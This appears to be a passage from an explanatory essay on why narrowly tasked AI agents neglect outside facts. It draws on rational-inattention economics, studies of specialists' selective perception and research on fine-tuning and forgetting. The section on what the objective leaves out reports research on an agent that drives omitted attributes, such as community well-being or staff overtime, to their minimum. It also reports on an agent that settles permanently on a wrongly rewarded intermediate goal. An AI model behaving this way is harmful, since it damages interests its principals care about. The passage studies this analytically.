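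Looking outside also becomes less worthwhile. With equal stakes and 2 bits, studying only kettle demand leaves a total loss of 1.40, and using the bits to follow the best mixture of the two variables lowers it only to 1.39. A judge can't conclude that an agent knows little about the economy just because it never consults economic data. But even perfect knowledge of kettle demand would leave 0.36 of the variance in household income unexplained, and the agent can infer this much only while the correlation stays at 0.8.

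### Firms that follow their own market

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt built the allocation rule into a model of a whole economy. Each firm sets the price of one good and can change it every quarter at no cost. The best price depends on conditions specific to the firm, such as its productivity or the demand for its product, and on economy-wide conditions, which change with total spending. All firms have access to information on the whole economy, but each can process only 3 bits per quarter, which it must divide between the two kinds of conditions.

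The authors used US consumer prices to estimate how much firm-specific conditions vary. Excluding sales, the average price change is 9.7%, far more than movements in the whole economy can explain. To match this figure, the model's firm-specific conditions must have a standard deviation 11.8 times that of total spending. Firms in the model then devote 96% of their attention to their own conditions and 4%, about an eighth of a bit, to the economy. Under the simple formula, they would ignore the economy entirely, because a variance ratio of 11.8², about 139, puts the threshold at 3.6 bits. In the full model they give it some attention because conditions persist from quarter to quarter, so what a firm learns now remains useful later.

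Prices in the model respond almost fully and immediately to firm-specific changes, but weakly and slowly to changes in total spending. Each firm loses only about a fifth of one percent of output from all imperfect pricing, and most of that loss comes from errors about its own conditions. The effect on the economy is large, though. If firms were fully informed, a change in total spending would move only prices, but in the model it affects real output for 20 quarters. Each firm's neglect can therefore be reasonable even when the combined result is far from what fully informed firms would produce.

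One firm's inattention also makes other firms less attentive. When other firms ignore a change in total spending, the general price level moves less, so each firm has less change to track. If all the other firms set perfect prices, a firm would give the economy about three times as much attention. An owner who tests one pricing agent among well-informed competitors may therefore overestimate how closely it would follow the economy in a market full of its own copies.

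Firms in the model adjust when the economy becomes more volatile, but not by enough. They move attention from their own conditions to total spending and make larger errors about both. A kettle agent in a turbulent economy might likewise become worse at judging kettle demand, and its owner could easily mistake this for a training fault.

The kettle agent sees its own sales, which reflect both local demand and the state of the economy. On Todd and Gigerenzer's reading, it would not need to study household income if sales reliably supply the same information. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt tested a similar possibility by letting firms follow their sales directly. With 3 bits, firms put all their attention on sales. They responded almost perfectly to changes in demand for their own product, but only half as much as they should have to changes in the economy. A change in the economy also affects wages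 and other firms' prices, which sales do not fully reveal. With 7 bits, firms paid some direct attention to the economy but still responded more strongly to local changes.

These results depend on a capacity of 3 bits, which the authors chose because it lets firms price well, without separate evidence that it is right. With 4 or 5 bits, the effects on output last about 8 or 5 quarters instead of 20. The model also leaves out the difficulty of the calculation itself. Its firms make mistakes only because of information they didn't take in, whereas a language model can have every relevant figure in its context window and still reason badly.

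### When learning leads to more of the same

The kettle agent has one price to set, however much it knows, but an investor can buy more of what it understands, and this can reverse the allocation rule. *Information Acquisition and Under-Diversification* (Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp, 2009) models an investor who chooses what to learn and then what to buy. Learning about an asset makes it less risky to that investor, who then expects to hold more of it. The same information is worth more to someone holding 100 shares than to someone holding 10, so the investor has even more reason to study that asset.

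A pricing agent and one of the paper's investors would use 2 bits differently on two variables that each have a variance of 1. The pricing agent wants to minimise the sum of the variances. One bit on each variable leaves ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, while 2 bits on one variable leave 1/16 + 1 ≈ 1.06, so it divides the bits equally. The investor wants to maximise the sum of the precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. One bit on each asset gives 4 + 4 = 8, while 2 bits on one asset give 16 + 1 = 17, so the investor studies only one.

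If the assets differ, this investor learns about the one with the highest squared Sharpe ratio, which is its squared expected excess return divided by its variance. When expected returns are equal, that is the asset the investor is already least uncertain about. The pricing agent, other things equal, instead attends to the variable it knows least about.

The result depends on the investor's attitude to risk and on what limits learning. The limit could be on bits, which multiply precision, or on the number of independent samples, each of which adds a fixed amount of precision. Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp compare sampling to drawing slips of paper from urns, with one urn per asset and a fixed total number of draws. They work through four combinations of risk attitude and learning limit.

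| Investor's preferences | Limit on learning | What the investor studies |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers to resolve uncertainty early | Bits | One asset |
| Aversion to a bet of fixed size falls as wealth rises | Bits | One asset |
| Aversion to a bet of fixed size does not depend on wealth | Bits | Anything, since every division is equally good |
| Aversion to a bet of fixed size does not depend on wealth | Independent samples | Mainly the assets it knows least about |

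Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp favour the limit on bits, partly because its predictions don't change if someone splits each share in two, and they cite data on concentrated portfolios to support it. The choice is less clear for an AI agent. One that reads customer reviews one after another is probably closer to the urns, while one that narrows a database search with each query is closer to the limit on bits.

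Learning can reinforce itself in this way only if the agent can also change its exposure. If the shop lets the kettle agent decide only the price, knowing more about kettles doesn't make kettles a larger part of its job. If the agent also controls what the shop stocks, it may fill the warehouse with kettles because it understands them best, which gives it more reason to study kettles and less to study anything else.

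Specialists in a group may study different things. In a market version of the model, investors with enough capacity choose to learn about different assets, because the ones that everyone wants become expensive. In Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model, however, each firm wants its price to be near the others', so firms ignore what other firms ignore. A group of agents is therefore more likely to neglect the same fact when each one gains by matching the rest.

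### Uncertain or wrong

An agent that allocates no bits to household income keeps its starting belief, or prior, about it. In the 2-bit example, the variance of household income therefore stays at 1. If the prior is correct, the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated. When sales fall, it will assign a slump the probability that past experience justifies. It will adjust its price too little in a real slump, but it won't be confident that there isn't one. Rational inattention alone therefore predicts neglect without misjudgement. Misjudgement also requires a wrong prior, the wrong stakes or an environment that has changed.

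Suppose the economy has become unstable and the true variance of household income is 16, but the agent still believes it is 1. With 2 bits, it uses both on local demand, as before. It expects an average squared error of 1 on household income, but the true average is 16, which brings its total loss to 17. If it had known the true variance, it would have used one bit on each variable and reduced the loss to 8. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that a wrong prior can be especially harmful in this theory because it also misdirects attention. The agent receives no information about household income, so it never gets the direct evidence that would correct its mistake.

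Misjudging the stakes does less damage in this example. Suppose errors about the two variables are equally harmful, but the agent's instructions lead it to treat local errors as sixteen times as harmful. With 3 bits, it ignores household income and its true loss is 1.25, compared with 1 for the best division. Its beliefs are still accurate, and it still knows how uncertain it is about income, but it has given too much of its capacity to the local variable.

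In *Firm Expectations and News*, Born, Enders and colleagues describe real firms that seem to misjudge the stakes. These firms have what the paper calls an "island illusion": they systematically underestimate how much the wider economy matters to their own performance. In surveys of Italian and German firms, expectations underreacted to news about the economy and overreacted to news about the firm itself. Limited attention with correct beliefs could explain the underreaction, since a firm may be late to take in news it hasn't studied. It doesn't explain the overreaction, because a firm that updates its beliefs correctly would not systematically overreact to news it has already processed.

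A sensible shortcut can make an agent confidently wrong when the environment changes. Suppose the agent has learned that household income and kettle demand have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation then falls to zero, perhaps because most buyers are now tourists. The agent continues to infer household income from kettle demand. It estimates its expected squared error at 0.4, but the true figure is 1.6. If it had ignored kettle demand and kept its original guess, the error would have been 1.

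To distinguish these cases, a judge needs to ask how sure the agent is about household income and compare its answers with how often it is right. Checking whether the agent mentions income isn't enough. An agent that gives a wide range and is right as often as it expects is neglecting income without misjudging it. One that gives a narrow range and is often wrong is mistaken about the economy, and giving it more capacity may not help if it uses the extra bits for information about kettles.

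### What the objective leaves out

In all these examples, the outside variable has some weight in the agent's objective. Each time that weight is cut to a quarter, the agent needs one more bit of capacity before it begins to follow the variable. If the weight is zero, the agent ignores the variable at any capacity.

Household income has some weight for an agent that maximises profit on kettles, even if the instructions don't mention it, because income affects that profit. But suppose warehouse staff have to work overtime whenever kettles sell quickly, and another department pays for it. The overtime matters to the company but doesn't affect kettle profit, so the agent would have no reason to take it into account even if it could predict the overtime perfectly.

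Such an agent may drive down the omitted variable rather than just ignore it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and gives an agent an objective that includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. The paper's first theorem is that if the agent's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the state would not be final, because the agent could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective, which would improve its score.

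The main example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. The squares of these four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. Diversity, like engagement, is costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

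Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero. The designers' total is 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. The system can still increase its own objective, so it continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation also shows early gains followed by losses, and the losses eventually come whichever two attributes the designers include in the objective.

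The first theorem doesn't prove that the person ends up worse off, as the authors acknowledge, because an attribute's minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either unreachable or bad for the person, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If the omitted attribute is an overtime bill that can't exceed a few thousand dollars, for example, the damage is limited. The conditions tend to hold when each additional unit of an attribute adds less value, or takes more resources to produce, than the last.

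Neither theorem assumes a shortage of information or computation. An agent with unlimited capacity and perfect knowledge would still reduce the attributes its objective omits, probably faster than a limited agent would. Bounded rationality therefore does not explain this kind of failure, although the failure may look like inattention from outside. More capacity would give a profit-maximising kettle agent a reason to study household income, but it would not help the warehouse staff. If an agent describes an outside fact accurately when asked, and still makes the same decision after its owner has raised every limit, the owner should check the objective.

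An objective can also go wrong by giving a small weight to something that should have none. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to a final goal with a large reward M. Once it goes for the final goal, it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designers mistakenly add a reward of M/20 for being at the intermediate goal, the agent gets the highest average reward by staying there permanently. This error keeps the agent from ever reaching the final goal, whereas the much larger, sixteenfold error in the stakes in the kettle example raised the loss by only a quarter, because it affected only what the agent studied.

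Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two changes that would prevent the losses in their model. The agent could leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain for the person. They admit that this is hard when nobody has listed the omitted attributes. Alternatively, the person could revise the objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use.

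Regular revision works only if the agent is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so helps its objective. If the agent might destroy something valuable for a negligible gain, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two changes leads to the best achievable state, under some further assumptions about the person's preferences and the resource limits. The person also has to revise the objective before the agent has moved far from the state the objective was chosen for, so a faster agent needs more frequent revisions.

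## Checking the prediction against human specialists

If working in one domain reduces attention to facts outside it, people who have spent years in one department or profession should show the effect. Simon ran one of the first tests in the same decade as his papers on satisficing. Management researchers, psychologists and economists have since run many more, with more mixed results.

### Simon's steel company

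In 1958 Simon and DeWitt Dearborn gave 23 executives a long written case about a steel company and asked which problem a new president should deal with first. Six of the executives worked in sales, five in production, four in accounting and eight in other jobs. According to the usually quoted figures, which appear in O'Reilly's *I'll See It When I Believe It*, 83% of the sales executives chose sales, compared with 29% of the others.

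Those percentages stand for five people out of six and five out of 17. Four of the five production executives thought the company most needed to clarify its organisation, compared with only four of the other 18. The three executives who named human relations worked in public relations, industrial relations and the medical department. Three of the four accountants chose sales, which seems to fit the pattern because all three had jobs analysing how profitable each product was.

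The pattern fits Simon's idea of subgoal identification, in which people judge by the smaller goal they know best, but the sample is very small. By Fisher's exact test, a gap as unlikely as the one for sales would come up by chance about one time in 20 if an executive's department made no difference to the answer. If one of those five sales executives had answered differently, the figure would have been about one in six. The executives may also have chosen their careers because of what they already thought mattered in business, in which case the job didn't cause the answer.

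Another difficulty is that the question allowed executives to name only one problem. An executive who noticed trouble in sales, production and staffing had to leave out two of them. The answers therefore show which problem each executive put first, but the executives may have noticed much more than they reported.

In 1988 James Walsh tested the idea again with 121 managers. He recorded their entire work histories and their beliefs about business, and used three measures of how they handled information in a loosely defined business problem. The managers were much less narrow than Dearborn and Simon's result had suggested.

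Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional Background as A Determinant of Executives' Selective Perception*, studied what top executives noticed in their own organisations instead of using a written case. The executives' functional background did not affect which changes they perceived in the organisation's environment, but it did affect which changes they perceived in the organisation's effectiveness. This fits poorly with the prediction that specialists will overlook information from outside the organisation.

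In *The selective perception of managers revisited*, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) replicated Dearborn and Simon's study and Walsh's, and concluded that the two studies had reached different results because they used different procedures. Managers perceived more broadly when the researchers encouraged them to identify more problems. The replication did not support the assumption, made by Walsh and others, that a career shapes a manager's beliefs, which then shape what the manager perceives.

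The replication did find that careers had some effect. Areas of experience were mostly negatively related to perceptions, so experience in an area more often went with missing a kind of problem than with spotting one. Beyer and colleagues called this "selective imperception". It is closer to neglect than Simon's original result, where the sales executives mainly stood out for naming sales.

Later work on careers and beliefs has not settled the matter. Stimpert and Duhaime (2008), in *How Influential is Experience?*, found no association between top managers' career experiences and their beliefs about how to run a company with many different businesses. They also describe two earlier studies of whether chief executives with backgrounds in finance, accounting or law tend to expand by buying other companies. One found that they did and the other that they didn't, although the samples were comparable.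 One explanation Stimpert and Duhaime discuss is that two people can draw different lessons from the same career.

The result about procedure is the most useful one here for judging an AI agent. If the owner asks the kettle agent for the main cause of the fall in sales and it answers "the price is too high", it may have picked that cause from a long list or considered no others. Asking for five causes would help the owner tell which it did.

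### What radiologists miss

Psychologists can test perception more directly by putting something unexpected in front of people while they work and asking afterwards whether they saw it. When people miss a fully visible object because they are concentrating on something else, psychologists call it inattentional blindness. In the best-known experiment, from 1999, viewers counted passes in a video of a ball game, and about half missed a person in a gorilla costume who walked through the scene.

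In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues adapted the gorilla experiment to test specialists. They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists (83%) missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review by Hults, Ding and colleagues.

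A gorilla on a lung scan has no medical significance, so a radiologist who misses it has not made a medical error. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, replaced the gorilla with medically important abnormalities. Fifty radiologists, half of them still in training, marked lung nodules on a practice scan and six further scans, following instructions that mentioned only nodules. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules.

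After the last scan, the radiologists were asked whether they had noticed anything else, including signs of breast cancer. A radiologist who had seen the mass but had no reason to mark it could therefore still report it, an opportunity Dearborn and Simon's executives did not have. Even so, 33 of the 50 (66%) did not report breast cancer and 15 (30%) did not report swollen nodes. A few of those who said yes to the direct questions had just said they noticed no other medical finding, so the true miss rates may be slightly higher.

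Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists and gave them a list of abnormalities to tick if present, including a breast mass and swollen nodes. Only one missed the mass and three missed the nodes. Nobody ticked these abnormalities for a normal scan, so the list didn't lead people to imagine them.

The difference between 66% and 3% shows that the mass was easy to see, but it doesn't measure the benefit of a broader instruction. The second group was shown the name of the correct answer. They also worked online and saw only two scans, rather than settling into a routine of searching for nodules. An open instruction, such as "report everything important", would have tested whether radiologists find the mass without a hint. All the results come from one scan, and the radiologists knew that no patient's care depended on their answers.

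Where a fact appears also seems to matter. The swollen nodes were inside the chest wall, near the area the radiologists were searching. More radiologists missed the breast mass, which was outside the chest wall.

An experiment on surgery, also in the review by Hults and colleagues, gives better evidence that working in one place leaves less attention for another. Seventy-three surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation, with a swab at the edge of the picture and a stitch near the centre. Of these, 39 counted the movements of two instruments while the other 34 only watched. The swab was noticed by 8% of those who counted and 47% of those who only watched. For the stitch, the figures were 90% and 91%. Both groups saw the same video, so the counting must explain most of the difference for the swab.

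A tool that improves performance on the main task can also make specialists more likely to miss something unexpected. In another experiment, surgeons steered a camera through a model of a head, with or without computer graphics that outlined the anatomy. Those with the graphics steered more accurately, but only one of 15 noticed either of two unexpected problems, a loose screw and an optic nerve in the wrong place. Of the 17 with an ordinary display, 12 noticed at least one. The difference was smaller in a later experiment with the same two problems, and the surgeons in the instrument-counting study missed no more with graphics than without.

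Focusing on one thing doesn't always make specialists find less elsewhere. In a second study, Williams and other colleagues told doctors that the patients in a set of abdominal scans were donating either a liver or a kidney. The doctors searched the named organ more thoroughly, yet found about as many abnormalities in the other one. They had to report anything of concern, which may have kept their attention divided. If so, the result supports giving specialists a narrow job and a standing duty to report problems, although the doctors found only 44% of the abnormalities overall.

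Hults and colleagues warn that few of these studies cleanly test inattentional blindness. Once a person has noticed one odd object, a second is no longer unexpected, and several experiments, including the one with the breast mass, used two odd objects. Radiologists also know that any scan may contain something unexpected. These objections concern the psychological mechanism and matter less for the practical question of whether a specialist on a narrow task overlooks something important.

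### Whether expertise makes it worse

Unlike a narrow instruction, which applies to a single task, specialist training lasts for years. Psychologists have argued that experts may notice more surprises, because they find the main task easier and have attention to spare, or fewer, because they have learned so well what to ignore. The calculations for the kettle agent also showed effects in both directions, since knowing the domain better freed capacity and higher stakes inside it used capacity up.

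Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022) conducted a meta-analysis of 14 samples with 1,153 people, *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, and found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed an unexpected object. Experts had 1.33 times the odds of noticing it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are also compatible with expertise having no effect or modestly reducing the odds. Whether the object was relevant to the experts' field made no notable difference.

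The results behind this average differ widely between studies. The table shows six of the comparisons in the meta-analysis, followed by two from a later experiment with fingerprint analysts.

| Experts and their task | Unexpected item | Experts who missed it | Less experienced people who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers making a traffic stop | Pistol on the dashboard | 25 of 75 (33%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |
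| Basketball players counting passes | Person in a gorilla costume | 9 of 24 (38%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Radiologists looking for lung nodules | Picture of a gorilla | 20 of 24 (83%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| Soldiers watching security footage | Woman leaving a suspicious parcel | 26 of 43 (60%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Anaesthetists watching an operation | Patient's head moving, leaking catheter | 21 of 31 (68%) | 18 of 46 (39%) |
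| Nurses managing a simulated patient | Diagnostic signs | 11 of 21 (52%) | 3 of 19 (16%) |
| Fingerprint analysts comparing prints | Small gorilla at the edge | 14 of 20 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Fingerprint analysts comparing prints | Large gorilla across the print | 18 of 20 (90%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Robson and Tangen (2023) describe the fingerprint experiment in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*. They recruited 40 professional analysts and 40 novices, mostly students, and had each person decide whether the prints in each of six pairs matched. The last pair contained a gorilla. In one version it was small and in a smudged or unremarkable part of the print. In the other it covered nearly the whole print, but its outline looked like ridges thickened by pressure. Analysts learn to disregard such thickening because pressure varies so much between prints.

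Analysts missed the large gorilla significantly more often than novices, although they spent about twice as long on the pair of prints. The difference for the small gorilla was not significant. Across all six pairs, analysts were right 93% of the time and novices 69%. Robson and Tangen therefore think analysts probably missed the gorilla because of their expertise, since people who are good at matching prints ignore thick ridges.

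This evidence is not very strong. Each cell had only 20 people, and the analysts were on average about twenty years older than the novices. When Robson and Tangen counted only people who mentioned the gorilla during the comparison itself, before any follow-up question, neither difference was significant. But age or motivation alone should have affected both versions in the same way, and the difference between analysts and novices was not the same in both.

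Experience within a profession seems to matter little. The radiologists who missed the breast mass had an average of 12.1 years of experience, compared with 12.8 for those who found it, and they were about as good at finding nodules. In the largest medical study in the review by Hults and colleagues, 699 anaesthetists and trainees assessed simulated patients, one of whom had a gorilla's head in the chest X-ray. Only 34 reported it, and experienced and inexperienced doctors did so at similar rates.

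People's current task therefore affects what they miss more reliably than the length of their training does. Training can still create a blind spot, most likely for information that was useless in every case the specialist learned from. A kettle agent fine-tuned on data from ten calm years might learn to treat changes in household income as noise. Its accuracy on ordinary days would then not show how well it handles a slump.

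### Fund managers in a recession

The surprises in these experiments came without warning, and no one was paid for noticing them. Professional investors, by contrast, know that the economy matters and profit from watching it at the right time. If people allocate attention as rational inattention predicts, investors should follow the economy more closely when it matters more.

Kacperczyk, Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp (2016) tested this with mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it, in *A Rational Theory of Mutual Funds' Attention Allocation*. In their model, fund managers divide limited attention between news about individual companies and news about the whole economy. In a recession the economy becomes more volatile, and investors demand a larger reward for taking risks. Both changes make news about the economy more valuable, so managers should shift attention to it, and back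 to individual companies when the recession ends.

Nobody can observe a manager's attention directly, but its effects on portfolios can be predicted. A manager who follows the economy well will tend to hold more shares before good economic news and fewer before bad news. A manager who follows companies will tend to own the ones whose profits later turn out better than expected. In a recession, the first pattern should therefore become stronger and the second weaker. Funds' portfolios and returns should also differ more from one another, because managers act on their own readings of the economy, and skilled managers should beat the market by more. Data on US funds supported the predictions about how portfolios moved with news, how much funds differed, and how much they earned.

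This counts against any simple version of the claim that specialists neglect the wider situation. Choosing shares is a narrow job, yet managers appear to pay attention to outside conditions when these become important. But the evidence is indirect. The data run from 1980 to 2005 and include only four US recessions, and recessions change many things besides the value of information.

Fund managers also have advantages that many specialists lack. The economy affects their results directly, they can quickly see from market prices that volatility has risen, and clients withdraw money from funds that do badly. The Italian and German firms in the surveys by Born and colleagues underreacted to economic news even though the economy affected their profits too. This may be because a firm can't easily tell how much of a bad year came from the economy, whereas a fund manager can compare each month's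 return with the market's.

### Scarcity and "bandwidth"

The most popular version of the idea that concentration has drawbacks comes from the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir. In their 2013 book *Scarcity*, they argue that people who are short of money, time or anything else they need "tunnel", meaning that they focus on the shortage and neglect other matters. They also argue that the shortage takes up mental "bandwidth", leaving less for other thinking. People often cite these two claims together, but the evidence for them differs.

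The main experiments on focus, which Anuj Shah and colleagues published in 2012, used games. Some players began "rich", with many guesses, shots or seconds per round, and others began "poor". Poor players concentrated harder on the current round. They also borrowed too much from later rounds when the rules allowed it, and so did worse overall. In one experiment, based on the television quiz *Family Feud*, some players could preview the next question while they answered the current one. The previews helped rich players but not poor ones. The poor players' failure to benefit is quite close to neglect of an outside variable, though with fewer seconds they also had less time to use the previews.

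Anandi Mani, Jiaying Zhao and colleagues published the best-known test of bandwidth in 2013. Shoppers at a New Jersey mall thought about how they would pay for a car repair and then took tests of reasoning and mental control. Poorer shoppers scored well below richer ones when the repair cost $1,500, but about the same when it cost $150. The researchers also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in India before and after the harvest, and the farmers did worse before it, when money was short.

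Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Zand Scholten soon questioned the statistics. The analysis had split shoppers into rich and poor, and they reported that the result weakened when they used each person's actual income. The original researchers replied that it remained reliable across the mall experiments taken together. Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang then randomly assigned low-income Americans to be tested shortly before or shortly after payday. Those tested before payday had less cash but did no worse on the cognitive tests.

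Attempts to repeat the game experiments have had mixed success. The 2012 paper also reported that poor players were more mentally tired afterwards. This was one of the results that failed to replicate in 2018, when Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir later repeated their own experiments with larger samples and again found that scarcity led to too much borrowing, but they could not reproduce the fatigue. In 2021 another team repeated 20 studies from the wider literature on the psychology of scarcity, with a mix of clear successes and failures.

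Some evidence from outside the laboratory still supports the bandwidth claim. Supreet Kaur and colleagues, including Mullainathan, paid some Indian factory workers part of their wages early. Although their piece rate stayed the same, these workers produced more and made fewer mistakes, which fits the idea that money worries had been distracting them.

The claim that scarcity makes people favour the present task over later ones is better supported than the claim that it makes them worse at thinking in general. Neither claim supports a rule that effort in one domain reduces understanding of everything outside it. Someone who says that an AI agent has "used up its bandwidth" is applying the less-supported claim to a system that researchers never tested.

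### From people to machines

The human evidence suggests that the kettle agent's instructions are a more likely cause of the neglect than its training. An agent told only to set a price should be less likely to mention signs of a slump than one told to report anything important. It should also mention outside causes more often if the owner asks for several causes of the fall in sales instead of one. Finally, it should be more likely to notice a sign of trouble among the sales records than one in a separate file, much as surgeons saw the stitch in the middle of the picture and missed the swab at the edge.

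The percentages don't apply to language models, and the mechanism may not either. A person sees fine detail only where their eyes are pointing, while a language model can draw on any part of its context window as it writes each word. A model that omits a fact may have registered it and left it out because nobody asked for it. Williams and colleagues distinguished what participants saw from what they reported by questioning them after the scan was no longer visible. A model asked the same question can look back at the records if they are still in its context window, so a correct answer shows that the fact was available, but not that it influenced the original decision.

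Some effects are easier to test in models than in people. An unexpected object surprises each person only once, but a developer can show the same object a thousand times to a model that keeps no memory between sessions, under both a narrow instruction and an open one. Studies of executives also leave some doubt about whether the executives chose their departments or were shaped by them. A developer can avoid this problem by fine-tuning one copy of a model on kettle sales and leaving another unchanged.

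Such a test can use text alone. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced medical finding or a line from the television series *Doctor Who*. Researchers could give a language model the same reports almost unchanged. The misplaced finding is more useful, because a model may spot the *Doctor Who* line just because it looks odd in a medical report, without considering what any of the findings mean.

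The fund managers' flexibility is harder to reproduce in an agent. They shifted their attention because they could tell that conditions had changed and they stood to gain by responding. An agent that gets the same inputs and instructions in a boom and in a recession has much less reason to shift its attention, even if it would reason well about the economy once someone raised the subject.

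## Checking what training for one domain costs elsewhere

Many experiments have compared an untuned model with a copy specialised in one domain, mostly mathematics, code, law or medicine. Some of the specialised copies got much worse outside their domain and others got better.

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and each step makes the model's output on the current examples slightly less wrong. The same parameters support other abilities, so a step that improves kettle pricing may also change how the model answers a question about inflation. If that answer gets worse, nothing in the kettle data corrects it, and the damage can build up over thousands of steps. Computer scientists call this catastrophic forgetting. Narrowing an agent through its instructions or inputs can't cause it, because the parameters stay the same.

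Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, demonstrated the effect with a tiny model of 2 million parameters. They trained it on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding with only the last three digits kept. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. They then repeated the training, but before each new task they had the model generate examples of the tasks it could already do and mixed these into the new data. With this method, called replay, the model forgot nothing. It therefore had room for all four tasks, and had lost the old ones only because the new data contained no examples of them.

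Some training steps can cause more forgetting than others. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper limit on the forgetting caused by one step. The limit is proportional to the learning rate, which sets the step's size, times the square root of the loss, which measures the model's error on the new examples. The risk is therefore greatest at the start of training, when the examples are unfamiliar and the loss is high, so the paper proposes smaller steps until the loss has come down.

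### How far the model moves

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers that a person or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Among versions that did equally well on the new task, the supervised ones had forgotten much more. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised training came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

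Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting under both methods was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model and the tuned one, measured on the new task. If the original model gives an answer a probability of *p* and the tuned model gives it *q*, the divergence is the sum of p × log<sub>2</sub>(p/q) over all answers. Suppose the original kettle agent blames a fall in sales on its price with probability 0.5 and on a slump with probability 0.5. The divergence is 0.03 bits if tuning moves these to 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.74 bits if it moves them to 0.9 and 0.1.

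Because large models are expensive to train repeatedly, the researchers tested the idea on a small image network that could recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image. The network could therefore solve the task in many equally good ways, some closer to its original behaviour than others. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

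On this account, reinforcement learning forgets less because it can only strengthen answers the model already gives fairly often. To check this, the researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's original outputs and used them for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The divergence is a useful warning because a developer can measure it without listing everything the model could do before. But it predicts only the overall amount of forgetting, so the kettle agent's owner can't use it to find out whether the agent got worse at economics or at French. Shenfeld and colleagues also have no explanation for why a large divergence disrupts old abilities, and they did not test frontier-size models.

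### When maths training helps and when it hurts

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone, using both methods on the same problems. They then tested it on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as coding and medical questions, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions. The table gives average scores.

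| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Supervised training and reinforcement learning both improved reasoning outside mathematics. (The paper reports 60.0 for reinforcement learning on this reasoning, but the four underlying scores average 51.0.) On the remaining tasks, supervised training cut the average score by more than half, while reinforcement learning raised it.

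In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model with supervised fine-tuning on 20,480 worked maths solutions. After one pass through the data, their results were much like those of Huan and colleagues. They then continued for eight passes. On several benchmarks outside mathematics, scores fell at first, and a developer who stopped then would have concluded that maths training harms performance in other domains. With more training, those scores recovered and ended above the original model's. Coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction-following from 64.2% to 68.9%.

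The benefit depended on the model's size and the quality of the solutions. A version with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every benchmark. When the researchers replaced the solutions with short human-written ones of mixed quality, the 14-billion-parameter model's coding score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, and even its score on a standard maths test dropped slightly. Worked solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised its coding and science scores. The game requires almost no knowledge, so the model probably learned a way of working, such as trying an approach, checking it and backtracking. If so, a million kettle prices without reasoning may teach an agent nothing useful elsewhere, while examples that test several explanations for a fall in sales could make it better at considering a slump as the cause.

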